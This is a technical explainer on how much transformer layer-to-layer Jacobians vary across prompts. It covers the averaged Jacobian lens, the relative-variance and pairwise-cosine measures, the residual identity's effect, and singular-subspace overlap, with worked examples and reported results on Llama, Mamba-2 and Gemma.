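# Measuring how much transformer layer Jacobians vary across prompts

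## What a layer-to-layer Jacobian is and why it depends on the prompt

A layer-to-layer Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in a neural network's internal state at one layer alters its state at a later layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, this matrix differs from prompt to prompt. The differences matter for the Jacobian lens, a tool for turning a model's internal states into readable words, because the lens uses one matrix averaged over a thousand prompts instead of a separate matrix for each prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

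### The residual stream and its blocks

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. At the start it encodes little more than the identity of the token, and by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 blocks that update them one after another. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, treat each update as one step of a dynamical system:

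h′ = h + f(h)

Here h is the vector that enters a block, h′ the vector that leaves it, and f(h) what the block adds.

A block has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the values of several thousand hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. In most current models, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length before each part. After the last block, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

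### What one entry means

Run a model on a prompt, raise coordinate j of the residual stream at an early layer by a tiny amount, and watch coordinate i at a later layer. If it moves 0.3 times as far, the entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian is 0.3. At width 4,096 there are about 16.8 million such entries for each pair of layers and positions. Together they form the matrix J_c, where c stands for the context, meaning the prompt together with the token position. The matrix predicts the effect of any small change δ, in whatever direction it points:

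F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + J_c δ

with F standing for everything the network does between the two layers.

As Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, the Jacobian's prediction is accurate only near the point where the matrix is computed, and its usable radius shrinks where the function curves strongly. For a single layer, that radius is fairly large. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the linear prediction with the true response for 46 randomly chosen one-layer Jacobians and finds an error of about 5% as long as the change stays below a tenth of the size of a reference activation.

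One hidden unit is enough to show why the matrix depends on the input. Let the unit be a ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and let the layer compute

F(h) = h + 2 · max(0, h − 1).

At h = 0.5 the unit is off, so a small increase in h raises the output by the same amount and the derivative is 1. At h = 3 the unit is on and adds twice the increase, so the derivative is 3. Two prompts that produce h = 0.5 and h = 3 therefore have different Jacobians (here single numbers), although the weights are the same. A linear network has the same Jacobian for every input. Without the ReLU, for example, this layer would be F(h) = 3h − 2, and its derivative would be 3 everywhere.

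In this example, a step is "small" if it doesn't cross the point where the unit switches off. From h = 3, a step down of 0.1 lowers the output by exactly 0.3. A step down of 2.5 crosses that point, and the output falls by 6.5 instead of the 7.5 the derivative predicts.

In a transformer, J_c also depends on the rest of the context and not only on h, a dependence that a one-unit network cannot show. Attention weights in later layers depend on the other tokens in the prompt, so the same small change to the same vector at a given position could have different effects in two prompts.

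These matrices can be compared by size and direction. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, measures size. The standard tool for direction is the singular value decomposition, which finds a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to mutually perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a factor called its singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) sends a change in the second input coordinate to the first output coordinate, doubled, and sends a change in the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate at its original size. Its singular values are 2 and 1, and its Frobenius norm is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24, because the squared singular values always add up to the squared norm. The later layer is most sensitive to changes along the input directions with the largest singular values. These directions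 can differ between two contexts even when their Jacobians have equal norms.

### Choices that fix the matrix

"The Jacobian between two layers" leaves several things open, and results from studies that settled them differently do not compare directly.

One way these matrices differ is in how many blocks they span. For a single block, the matrix is the identity plus the derivative of f, the block's update to its input, because the residual connection copies the input forward. Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 single-block matrices for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and of OLMo 3 7B, an open model of the same width from the Allen Institute for AI. They passed the activation of each sample's last token through an isolated copy of the block, with no other tokens present. A lone token always has an attention weight of 1, so these matrices exclude attention routing (the dependence of attention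 weights on the prompt). Any variation among them comes from the MLP and the normalisation.

The chain rule gives the Jacobian across many blocks by multiplying the one-block matrices and, in a full prompt, also adding up the paths that run through other positions. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the first of two stages has slope 1 and the second has slope 0 in one context, and these slopes are swapped in another. The slope through both stages is 0 in each context, so its average is 0, but each stage has an average slope of ½, and the product of those averages is ¼. Averaging over contexts for a long span therefore requires each context's matrix for the whole span.

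The Jacobian's start and end points also need care. Gurnee and colleagues stop at the next-to-last layer in their default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final block sometimes added noisy artefacts to the readout. At the other end, "layer ℓ" can mean the vector that enters block ℓ or the one that leaves it. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lens files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, at first used the wrong one. The resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, so the difference could have been mistaken for noise. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead starts from the embedding of one input token and differentiates the final hidden state with respect to it, to trace a prediction back to particular words.

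When the source and target are the same position, the Jacobian includes an identity matrix from the residual connection. This term is absent when the target is a later position, because only attention carries information between positions. The identity is the same in every context, so it makes Jacobians look more alike. In the Olmo collection, rows from a randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with rows from the trained model, which dropped to 0.008 after the identity was subtracted.

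Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, avoid the identity by looking one token ahead. They computed exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last at eight positions in each of 96 prompts, which gives 768 matrices for each of four open models. The prompts ranged from Wikipedia text in six languages to SQL queries, recipes and contract clauses. Jacobians at different lags can differ greatly in size. Yan and colleagues measured the squared norm for every pair of source and target positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the source and target were the same position or close together. The rest involved a few positions that influenced, or responded to, much of the prompt.

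A study can also combine targets. The formula of Gurnee and colleagues averages over the current and all later positions, whereas their pseudocode sums over them. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the reference procedure, which sums over targets, averages over source positions within a prompt, and then averages over prompts. It leaves out the last position and the first 16, because the earliest tokens tend to attract attention regardless of their content and have atypical activations. In a 128-token prompt, that leaves 111 positions and 6,216 source-target pairs. If the formula means an equal average over all pairs, the summed version is 56 times larger, and the normalisation before the unembedding removes this factor. Ratios of norms can therefore be compared across the two conventions, but raw norms cannot. Summing over targets still differs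 from using a single target, because responses that change from token to token partly cancel in the sum.

Finally, a nudge can change the attention weights, and the Jacobian can include or omit this effect. A frozen-pattern Jacobian omits it by holding the weights at their values for the prompt, but still captures how attention carries the nudge between positions.

### Computing the matrix

One backward pass of backpropagation from output coordinate i gives the derivatives of that coordinate with respect to every coordinate at every earlier layer and position. These derivatives form one row of the Jacobian for each earlier layer and position. At width 4,096, a complete Jacobian therefore takes 4,096 backward passes, and the same passes give the Jacobians for all earlier source layers. A thousand prompts need about 4.1 million rows for each source layer. In practice, one pass handles a batch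 of output coordinates.

Summing over targets likewise takes little computation, because one pass started from coordinate i at every target position returns the sum. Getting a separate matrix for each target requires separate passes. Studying variation therefore takes more computation and storage than fitting a lens. One matrix of width 4,096 takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision, so a thousand of them take 67 gigabytes for each layer, while a running average takes the space of one. Published lens files hold only that average, and nobody can recover the spread from them. The Jacobian of a whole sequence is even larger. For 128 tokens it would have 275 billion entries, or about 1.1 terabytes. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how perturbations grow during step-by-step reasoning, avoids this problem by differentiating one sub-block at a time.

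*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports the running time of a fit on Inkling, a wider model from Thinking Machines. Each prompt took 96 backward passes of 64 coordinates each, or about 526 seconds on one machine with eight H200 GPUs. With two such machines, the 250 prompts took 18.6 hours, and a thousand would have taken about three days.

Random projections are the usual way to reduce the number of backward passes. A backward pass can start from any weighted combination of output coordinates, so the weights can be a random vector v whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The pass returns the row vᵀJ_c, and multiplying v by this row gives a full matrix, v vᵀJ_c, whose expected value is J_c. The lens for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *jspace-lenses* uses 1,000 prompts and 32 projections of this general type. Running 32 passes per prompt instead of 4,096 reduces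 the number of passes by a factor of 128.

A small number of random projections estimates a mean Jacobian much better than it estimates the Jacobian J_c of a single context. With 32 projections of ±1 entries, the expected squared error of the estimate is (4,096 − 1)/32, or about 128, times the squared norm of J_c, so the error is typically about 11 times as large as the matrix itself. Averaging over a thousand prompts, with fresh projections for each, reduces the squared error to about 0.13 of the typical squared norm. A few dozen projections are often enough to estimate the squared Frobenius norm of a single J_c, because it equals the squared length of vᵀJ_c on average. Forward-mode differentiation gives the response J_c v to a single input direction v without computing the rest of the matrix.

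### The Jacobian lens and its average

The lens assigns to each layer ℓ the mean Jacobian

J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, source positions t, and target positions t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Gurnee and colleagues took the average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and let the model's own output stage do the rest:

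lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J̄_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The lens uses the top few tokens to describe the activation. It multiplies the whole activation by a matrix that is guaranteed to be accurate only for small changes, so the readout is approximate even before the averaging.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over prompts because, they argue, a Jacobian from a single prompt "conflates two kinds of structure": the model's general disposition to put a concept into words, and the use that the current prompt makes of the concept. For example, a push along a residual-stream direction that represents Canada might raise the score of "Ottawa" in a prompt that asks for a country's capital, and of "beaver" in a prompt about national animals. If the same push also makes the word "Canada" a little more likely in both prompts and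 in most other contexts, averaging keeps that shared effect and dilutes the prompt-specific ones. On this argument, the mean is the object of interest and the variation between prompts is a nuisance.

The argument assumes that a shared effect exists and is large enough to survive averaging, which the definition of a mean doesn't guarantee. With half the prompts at h = 0.5 and half at h = 3, the ReLU layer above has a mean derivative of 2, which is wrong for every prompt. If the derivatives were +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the other half, the mean would be 0, and the lens would miss a direction that has a strong effect in every context. Ostrow and colleagues write that "an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." Gurnee and colleagues found the matrices "sometimes heavy-tailed enough that the choice of estimator matters", and tried medians and removing outlying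 prompts alongside the plain mean, with fairly similar results.

The exact matrix for a prompt, J_c, does not always give a better readout than J̄. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three open models. J_c put the right intermediate concept first more often in two of them and less often in the third. That comparison depends on the purpose of the readout as well as on the matrices. Replacing J_c with J̄ discards the remainder, J_c − J̄, so a more basic question is how large this remainder is compared with J_c in a trained model.

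## Relative variance around the mean Jacobian

Relative variance expresses the remainder, J_c − J̄, as a fraction of the matrix it came from. It is the average squared distance of J_c from the mean, divided by the average squared size of J_c:

V = E‖J_c − J̄‖² / E‖J_c‖²

E is the average over contexts, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. V is 0 when every context has the same Jacobian and 1 when the mean Jacobian is zero.

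V measures the error from using J̄ in place of J_c to predict the response to a small change in the residual stream. If the change is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared error is V times the average squared response. No fixed matrix gives a smaller average squared error, because the mean minimises the average squared distance to the Jacobians. For a particular direction, the relative squared error can be much larger or smaller than V.

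Expanding the square gives a simpler formula. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the inner product of two matrices, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Then

E‖J_c − J̄‖² = E‖J_c‖² − 2⟨E J_c, J̄⟩ + ‖J̄‖² = E‖J_c‖² − ‖J̄‖²

and therefore

1 − V = ‖J̄‖² / E‖J_c‖².

Now draw two contexts, c and c′, independently. The average of ⟨J_c, J_c′⟩ is ⟨J̄, J̄⟩, which is ‖J̄‖², so

1 − V = E⟨J_c, J_c′⟩ / E‖J_c‖².

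The quantity 1 − V is thus the agreement between the Jacobians of two independent contexts, relative to their average squared size. Ostrow and colleagues use the same identity for one input direction at a time. The identity implies that the mean Jacobian can vanish when the Jacobians of different contexts are merely unrelated, even if no two contexts have opposite effects.

In a simple example, the population consists of two equally common contexts, whose Jacobians are the diagonal matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(2, −1). Both double a change in the first coordinate, but one preserves a change in the second coordinate and the other reverses its sign. Their mean is diag(2, 0), with squared norm 4. Each matrix has squared norm 5 and lies at squared distance 1 from the mean, so V is 1/5, or 0.2.

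### Estimating V from a sample

If the same two matrices are instead a sample from a large population, 0.8 is too high an estimate of 1 − V, because each matrix is compared with a mean that includes it. Comparing the two matrices only with each other gives an inner product of 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, and dividing by their squared norm of 5 gives an estimate of 0.6. The original 0.8 is the average of this 0.6 and the value of 1 for each matrix paired with itself.

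The same thing happens with n sampled contexts. The squared norm of their mean M is

‖M‖² = (1/n²) (Σ_i ‖J_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨J_i, J_j⟩).

The first sum has n terms and the second has n(n − 1). Taking expected values and dividing by E‖J_c‖² gives

E‖M‖² / E‖J_c‖² = (1 − V) + V/n.

If R is ‖M‖² divided by the sample's average squared norm, the corrected estimate of 1 − V is (nR − 1)/(n − 1). For the pair above, that is (2 · 0.8 − 1)/1 = 0.6. The numerator and denominator of the corrected ratio are each unbiased, but the ratio has a small bias when norms vary. This bias shrinks as the sample grows.

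The correction matters most when the Jacobian varies greatly across contexts. If the true value of 1 − V is 0.033, the uncorrected estimate would be about 0.063 with 32 contexts and 0.038 with 200. The norm of the sample mean would be 25% of the typical Jacobian norm with 32 contexts and 19% with 200, compared with a true value of 18%. Wang and Reid warn of this effect in their study of Mamba-2, and no longer treat an earlier ratio from 32 samples as a property of the model.

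The same bias arises when comparing models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares the geometry of averaged Jacobians from 23 language models, using a similarity score corrected so that unrelated models score 0 on average. Models from different families score 0.78 in late layers, and shuffling the word labels lowers the score to 0.002.

These quantities can be computed from a running sum of the Jacobians and a running sum of their squared norms, without storing every matrix, so anyone fitting a lens could publish V by tracking one extra number per layer. Random projections also work if all contexts share the same random vectors v, because the inner product of the rows vᵀJ_c and vᵀJ_c′ equals ⟨J_c, J_c′⟩ on average. At width 4,096, 200 contexts with 32 shared vectors need 6,400 backward passes instead of 819,200. The random vectors then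 add a standard error of at most 25% to each estimate, ‖J̄‖² and E‖J_c‖².

V also determines how many contexts are needed to estimate the mean reliably. The expected squared error of a mean over n independent contexts, relative to ‖J̄‖², is V/((1 − V)n). With 1,000 contexts, the estimate is typically off by 17% of ‖J̄‖ when 1 − V is 0.033, and by 3% when 1 − V is 0.537.

### Pairwise cosine and differences in size

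Mean pairwise cosine is closely related to 1 − V. It is the inner product of two contexts' Jacobians divided by the product of their norms, averaged over pairs of contexts. Dividing by the norms rescales every Jacobian to the same norm, so all contexts count equally. When the norms are already equal, the mean cosine agrees with 1 − V.

They come apart when contexts differ in strength. Let half of the contexts have the Jacobian J and the other half 3J. Every pairwise cosine is 1, because the matrices differ only in scale. The mean is 2J, with a squared norm of 4‖J‖² against an average of 5‖J‖², so V is 0.2. The population of diag(2, 1) and diag(2, −1) also has a V of 0.2, although there the matrices have equal norms and differ in what they do. V alone cannot tell these cases apart, but it splits into two factors that can:

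1 − V = [(E‖J_c‖)² / E‖J_c‖²] × [average cosine, with each pair weighted by the product of its norms]

The factor on the left depends only on the Jacobians' norms and is below 1 whenever those norms vary. It is an upper bound on 1 − V, however well the Jacobians' directions agree.

A single outlier can therefore dominate V. Suppose 99 contexts share one Jacobian of norm 1, and one context has an unrelated Jacobian of norm 10. The average squared norm is (99 + 100)/100 = 1.99, and just over half of it comes from the outlier. The squared norm of the mean is about 0.99, so V is 0.50, while the mean pairwise cosine is 0.98. Someone who saw only V would conclude that the Jacobian varies a lot, even though it is the same in 99 of the 100 contexts.

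Large inequalities of this kind occur in transformers. In Yan and colleagues' data on Qwen3-8B, a few source-target pairs dominate, and this concentration increases with depth even as the total squared norm falls. If a tenth of the pairs held all of the squared norm, 1 − V could not exceed 0.1, even if the matrices in that tenth were identical. V computed over all pairs could therefore rise towards the output while the Jacobians at any fixed distance between source and target became more alike. Computing V separately for each distance avoids this problem.

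V is the right measure of error in a predicted response, where large responses should count for more. Cosine is better for checking whether the Jacobian does the same thing in an ordinary context. The lens falls between these two cases because its normalisation step removes the overall scale of J̄h, but only after large-norm contexts have skewed J̄ towards their own Jacobians. This is one reason to consider outlier filters when fitting a lens.

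Neither number measures whether the variation is useful. Mackey and colleagues suggest that context "adds noise to the signal" when a readout uses the exact Jacobian for each prompt. V measures the size of the Jacobian's context-specific part, which would be the same whether that part was noise or something the model needed for that prompt.

### What the residual connection adds

A same-position Jacobian can be written as J_c = I + F_c, where I is the residual connection's identity matrix and F_c is everything the blocks add. Suppose the F_c of different contexts are unrelated and average to zero, and each has a quarter of the squared norm of I. Then, on average, the inner product of two Jacobians is ‖I‖² and the squared norm of each is 1.25‖I‖². Their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though the cosine between the learned parts alone would be 0.

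More generally, if ‖F_c‖² is r times ‖I‖², the identity by itself produces a cosine of 1/(1 + r), which changes with depth because r does. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the norm of the one-block Jacobian without the identity falls from 0.963 of the full norm in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. If F_c had those relative sizes in each context and was perpendicular both to I and to its counterparts in other contexts, the cosine would still rise from 0.07 to 0.73. Agreement between contexts could therefore rise steeply with depth because of the identity alone.

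They measured the overlap between a matrix's leading input and output directions, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix. For the full Jacobian, this overlap rose with depth to about 0.70. When they subtracted the identity, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

The identity matrix I should be subtracted when testing whether the learned computations agree, and when comparing layers, training stages or models, because r differs among them. It should stay in when measuring how well J̄ predicts a response, because the copied signal is part of the response and J̄ does capture it.

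Subtracting I can mislead over long spans, where later blocks may erase much of what the residual connection copied. Suppose they erase all of it, and each context's Jacobian is an unrelated matrix G_c with a quarter of the squared norm of I. The true cosine between contexts is 0, but subtracting I raises it to 0.8, creating the agreement it was meant to remove. It is safer to subtract αI, the multiple of the identity closest to J̄, where α is the average diagonal entry of J̄. This α is 1 in the example with F_c and 0 in the one with G_c. Since α comes from the data, a study should report results with and without the subtraction.

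How much of the identity to subtract also depends on how a study combines targets. If it sums over targets, the identity appears once for each source position, because one target is at that same position. If it averages equally over the 6,216 source-target pairs of a 128-token prompt, the identity has weight 1/56, because 111 of the pairs have the same source and target position. If it uses only targets later than the source, the identity doesn't appear and nothing needs to be subtracted.

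### Domains, prompts and positions

A single V lumps together differences of several kinds. Two contexts may be positions in the same prompt, come from different prompts of the same type, or come from different domains, such as news and computer code. Let J̄_p be the mean over positions in a prompt and J̄_g the mean over all contexts in a domain. The squared distance then divides exactly:

E‖J_c − J̄‖² = E‖J̄_g − J̄‖² + E‖J̄_p − J̄_g‖² + E‖J_c − J̄_p‖²

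The terms on the right-hand side measure, from left to right, differences between domains, between prompts in a domain, and between positions in a prompt. The cross terms are zero because deviations from a group's mean average to zero within the group. Dividing each term by E‖J_c‖² gives three shares that add up to V.

The safest way to estimate the shares is from inner products between different contexts. Using the group means directly repeats the self-comparison problem: the mean of eight positions still contains an eighth of the variance between positions, which makes prompts look more different than they are. Suppose the average inner product, as a fraction of the average squared norm, has these values:

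| Pair of contexts | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, different positions | 0.5 |
| Same domain, different prompts | 0.3 |
| Different domains | 0.2 |

Positions then account for 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, prompts for 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and domains for 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Their sum, 0.8, is V for a population with many domains.

V depends on the sampling design as well as the population. Taking one position from each prompt, with all prompts from one domain, would give a V of 0.7, but wouldn't show how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is between positions. Averaging the Jacobians within each prompt before comparing them, as a lens fit does, removes most of the variation between positions. With 111 positions per prompt, this would lower V from 0.8 to about 0.6. V can therefore be low for prompt averages even when the Jacobians differ greatly between individual tokens.

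Ostrow and colleagues computed matrices at eight positions in each of 96 prompts, six from each of 16 datasets, so their matrices can be split this way. That gives 2,688 pairs of matrices within prompts, 15,360 between prompts in the same dataset, and 276,480 between datasets. The last number overstates the evidence about domains, because there are only 16 datasets. Six of these are Wikipedia in different languages, so the split would also mix the effects of language and genre.

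### Measurements on Mamba-2 and on a transformer

Wang and Reid measured pairwise cosine directly, but on Mamba-2, which is not a transformer. Mamba-2 has a residual stream and a stack of blocks, but instead of attention it uses a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token, to carry information from one position to the next. The version they tested has 2.7 billion parameters, 64 blocks and a residual stream of width 2,560.

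They took 200 WikiText prompts that they had not used to fit their lens and picked one random position in each. At every eighth layer from 0 to 56, they computed the exact Jacobian from that position to the same position at the end of the network. The mean pairwise cosine rose with depth, from 0.033 at layer 0 to 0.537 at layer 56. The table also gives the V that each cosine would imply if all contexts had equal norms, and the relative size of the learned part at which the identity alone would produce that cosine.

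| Layer | Mean pairwise cosine | V if norms are equal | ‖F_c‖²/‖I‖² if only the identity is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.97 | 29 |
| 32 | 0.161 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| 56 | 0.537 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

At layer 0, the Jacobians of two contexts are close to unrelated as whole matrices, though Wang and Reid found that their strongest output directions overlap considerably. The result for layer 56 is harder to interpret because Wang and Reid do not mention subtracting the identity. If they left it in, the shared identity would explain the entire cosine even if the learned part were only slightly smaller than the identity. Ostrow and colleagues note that transformer Jacobians also become more aligned with the identity near the output.

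The increase with depth could also arise because Jacobians from later layers span fewer blocks. The Jacobian from layer 0 passes through about 63 later blocks, the one from layer 32 through 31, and the one from layer 56 through only 7. Small variations across prompts compound as more blocks are multiplied together. In a toy model where each block multiplies its input by a single number that varies independently of the other blocks, 1 − V for the whole span is the product of the values for each block. If 1 − V is 0.95 for every block, it is 0.04 after 63 blocks, 0.20 after 31 and 0.70 after 7. These figures are not far from the measured cosines, even though every layer in the toy model is equally stable. Real blocks are matrices and their variations are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but the Mamba-2 result cannot by itself show that late layers respond more consistently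 than early ones. Measuring spans of equal length, with and without the identity, would address both explanations.

The sample also leaves out differences between domains, because all the text comes from WikiText. With only one position per prompt, it cannot separate variation across prompts from variation across positions. The 200 contexts form 19,900 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each context appears in 199 of them, so an error estimate has to resample contexts instead of pairs.

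The cosines also describe a different matrix from the one in the fitted lens, which sums effects on later positions. If the lens were the mean of the layer-0 Jacobians in this experiment, its norm would be about 0.18 times that of a typical Jacobian. Wang and Reid found a ratio of roughly 0.51 to 0.72 in early layers. They do not establish where this larger component comes from, and they caution that the low cosines do not explain how well the lens works.

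Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) ran a related comparison on a transformer in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They wanted to steer activations without recomputing Jacobians for every prompt, which works only if the Jacobians stay similar. For each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 one-block Jacobians at the last token and compared every pair. Their similarity score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. With prompts on a single concept, "cloud", the middle layers reached about 0.5, and similarity was more even across layers. This suggests that part of the variation depends on subject matter, which splitting the variation into domain and prompt components would show.

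The score compares the leading output directions of two matrices, weighted by their singular values. It does not depend on which input directions lead to them or on the sign of the response, so a score of 0.8 does not correspond to a cosine of 0.8. For example, diag(2, 1) and diag(2, −1) get the maximum score of 1, but their cosine is 0.6. When the score includes all directions, it is never lower than the cosine. The Gemma matrices also contain the identity and span one block each. One-block Jacobians can agree closely even when the same network's full-depth Jacobians hardly agree, as the toy model illustrates.

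## Overlap of leading singular subspaces

Subspace overlap measures how closely Jacobians from different contexts agree in the input directions to which they are most sensitive, or in the output directions in which their responses are strongest. It is a looser comparison than the cosine, which is high only when the same inputs lead to the same outputs. Two Jacobians can have a cosine close to zero and still produce most of their responses in the same few directions.

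In the singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are the input directions (often called right singular vectors), the columns of U are the output directions (often called left singular vectors), and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values from largest to smallest. The first m columns of V span the leading input subspace, and the first m columns of U span the leading output subspace.

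### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two m-dimensional subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until there are m angles. To compute them for outputs, put the leading output directions of the two Jacobians into matrices U_m and U′_m. The singular values of U_mᵀU′_m are the cosines of the principal angles, and their mean square is

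s = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_m)/m = ‖U_mᵀU′_m‖²/m.

The overlap is 1 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The same formula with V in place of U gives the overlap of the input subspaces.

Some studies use the projector distance instead. The matrix P = U_mU_mᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace, and the distance between two such projectors is

‖P − P′‖ = √(2m(1 − s)).

This contains the same information as s, but its maximum, √(2m), grows with m, so s is easier to compare between studies.

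For example, tilting a plane in three-dimensional space by 60° about a line in the plane gives a second plane that shares that line with the first, so the principal angles between them are 0° and 60°. The mean squared cosine is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and the projector distance is √1.5, or about 1.22.

A random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, a fraction m/d of any vector's squared length, so the chance level of s is m/d. For planes in three dimensions, the chance level is 0.67, so an s of 0.625 means slightly less overlap than two random planes have on average. For 16 directions at a width of 2,560, the chance level is 0.00625, and an s of 0.1 would be 16 times that.

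Overlap means little when m is close to d, because two m-dimensional subspaces always share at least 2m − d dimensions. For example, two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line. With m = 2,000 and d = 2,560, s cannot fall below 0.72, and its chance level is 0.78. At m = d, both subspaces are the whole space, so s is always 1.

### Close singular values

Even a small m can give a misleading result if it separates singular values that are nearly equal. The leading output direction of diag(2, 1) is the first axis. Changing both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.05 turns that direction by only 3°, but the same change to diag(1.01, 1) turns it by 42°. Two contexts could therefore have almost the same Jacobian and quite different leading directions. The plane that contains both directions does not move, so the instability disappears if m is large enough to include the whole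 group of similar singular values.

The theory of Ostrow and colleagues includes a condition of this kind. They model each Jacobian as a shared part plus a context-specific part. In their model, the mean Jacobian has the same leading directions as the shared part if the context-specific part that remains after averaging is small compared with the gaps between the shared singular values, not just with the singular values themselves. A low s should therefore count as evidence of variation only if the singular values drop clearly after the first m, or if s stays low for several choices of m.

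### Scores that use more of the matrix

The mean squared cosine gives all m directions equal weight, regardless of their singular values. It also ignores which input direction maps to which output direction. Suppose one Jacobian maps the first input axis to the first output axis and the second to the second, while another swaps the outputs, all with equal strength. With m = 2, both the input and output subspaces match exactly, but the cosine between the matrices is 0.

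Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, use a measure that does depend on the pairing. It extends work by Li and Papyan on image classifiers. They take the singular directions U′ and V′ of one Jacobian and use them to re-express another Jacobian, J:

A = U′ᵀ J V′

If the input-output pairs of the first Jacobian are also pairs of J, then A is diagonal. The mis-coupling score is the share of A that lies off the diagonal,

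‖A − Diag(A)‖ / ‖A‖,

where Diag(A) keeps only the diagonal entries. It runs from 0, when every pair matches, to 1, when none does. Aubry and colleagues apply it to one-block Jacobians without the residual connection's identity, so the identity cannot create agreement.

Most of their results, including a correlation between coupling and benchmark performance, concern different layers on the same prompt. They also compare Jacobians at different token positions, which is closer to measuring variation across contexts. When the source and target positions are the same, they find strong coupling between the leading directions of different tokens. Randomly initialised models show no such coupling, so it comes from training and not from the architecture alone. Coupling is less consistent when the source and target positions differ and attention carries the change from one to the other. They compare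 tokens only within a prompt, so their results don't show how much the directions change between prompts.

Skifstad and colleagues started from this measure but changed it considerably. Their score for two matrices W and X is

sim_m(W, X) = ‖A‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖), with A = (U_W Σ_W)ᵀ (U_X Σ_X).

Each U here holds the first m output directions, and each Σ holds the first m singular values. The nuclear norm ‖A‖_* is the sum of the singular values of A. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and, in effect, weights the cosines of the principal angles by the singular values of the directions involved. If all the singular values are equal, it becomes the mean cosine of the principal angles rather than the mean squared cosine.

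This formula does not use the input directions V. When m includes all directions, the score is the highest cosine between the two matrices that any rotation or reflection of one matrix's input space can produce.

The table compares diag(2, 1) with three other matrices. The columns for leading directions use m = 1, and the weighted score uses m = 2.

| Second matrix | Cosine | Leading input, s | Leading output, s | Weighted score | Mis-coupling |
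|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, −1) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(1, 2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The matrix in the second row has the same output directions and strengths as diag(2, 1), but the inputs that produce them are swapped. The weighted score is at its maximum, while the cosine is 0 and mis-coupling is complete. In the third row, the strong and weak directions are swapped, so the leading directions are perpendicular, although this pair has the highest cosine of the three.

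### The similarity of Gemma's Jacobians

The Gemma-2-2B result in the previous section used the weighted score, which was about 0.8 in early and late layers for unrelated prompts and about 0.5 in the middle layers for prompts on a single concept. Skifstad and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. They also mixed very different kinds of prompts, such as computer code with Japanese text, or code with adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Similarity was higher within each kind of prompt than between kinds, but prompts of different kinds still had some similarity. The agreement is therefore not limited to one model or one narrow set of prompts, though it is less certain what the agreement consists of.

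One difficulty is that the singular values are very unequal. Skifstad and colleagues plotted them for related prompts, and each Jacobian's singular values peaked sharply at the top, with similar profiles across prompts. If a single singular value dominates both matrices, the score reduces to the absolute cosine between their leading output directions. A score of 0.8 would then mean that those directions are 37° apart, and would contain almost no information about the remaining ones.

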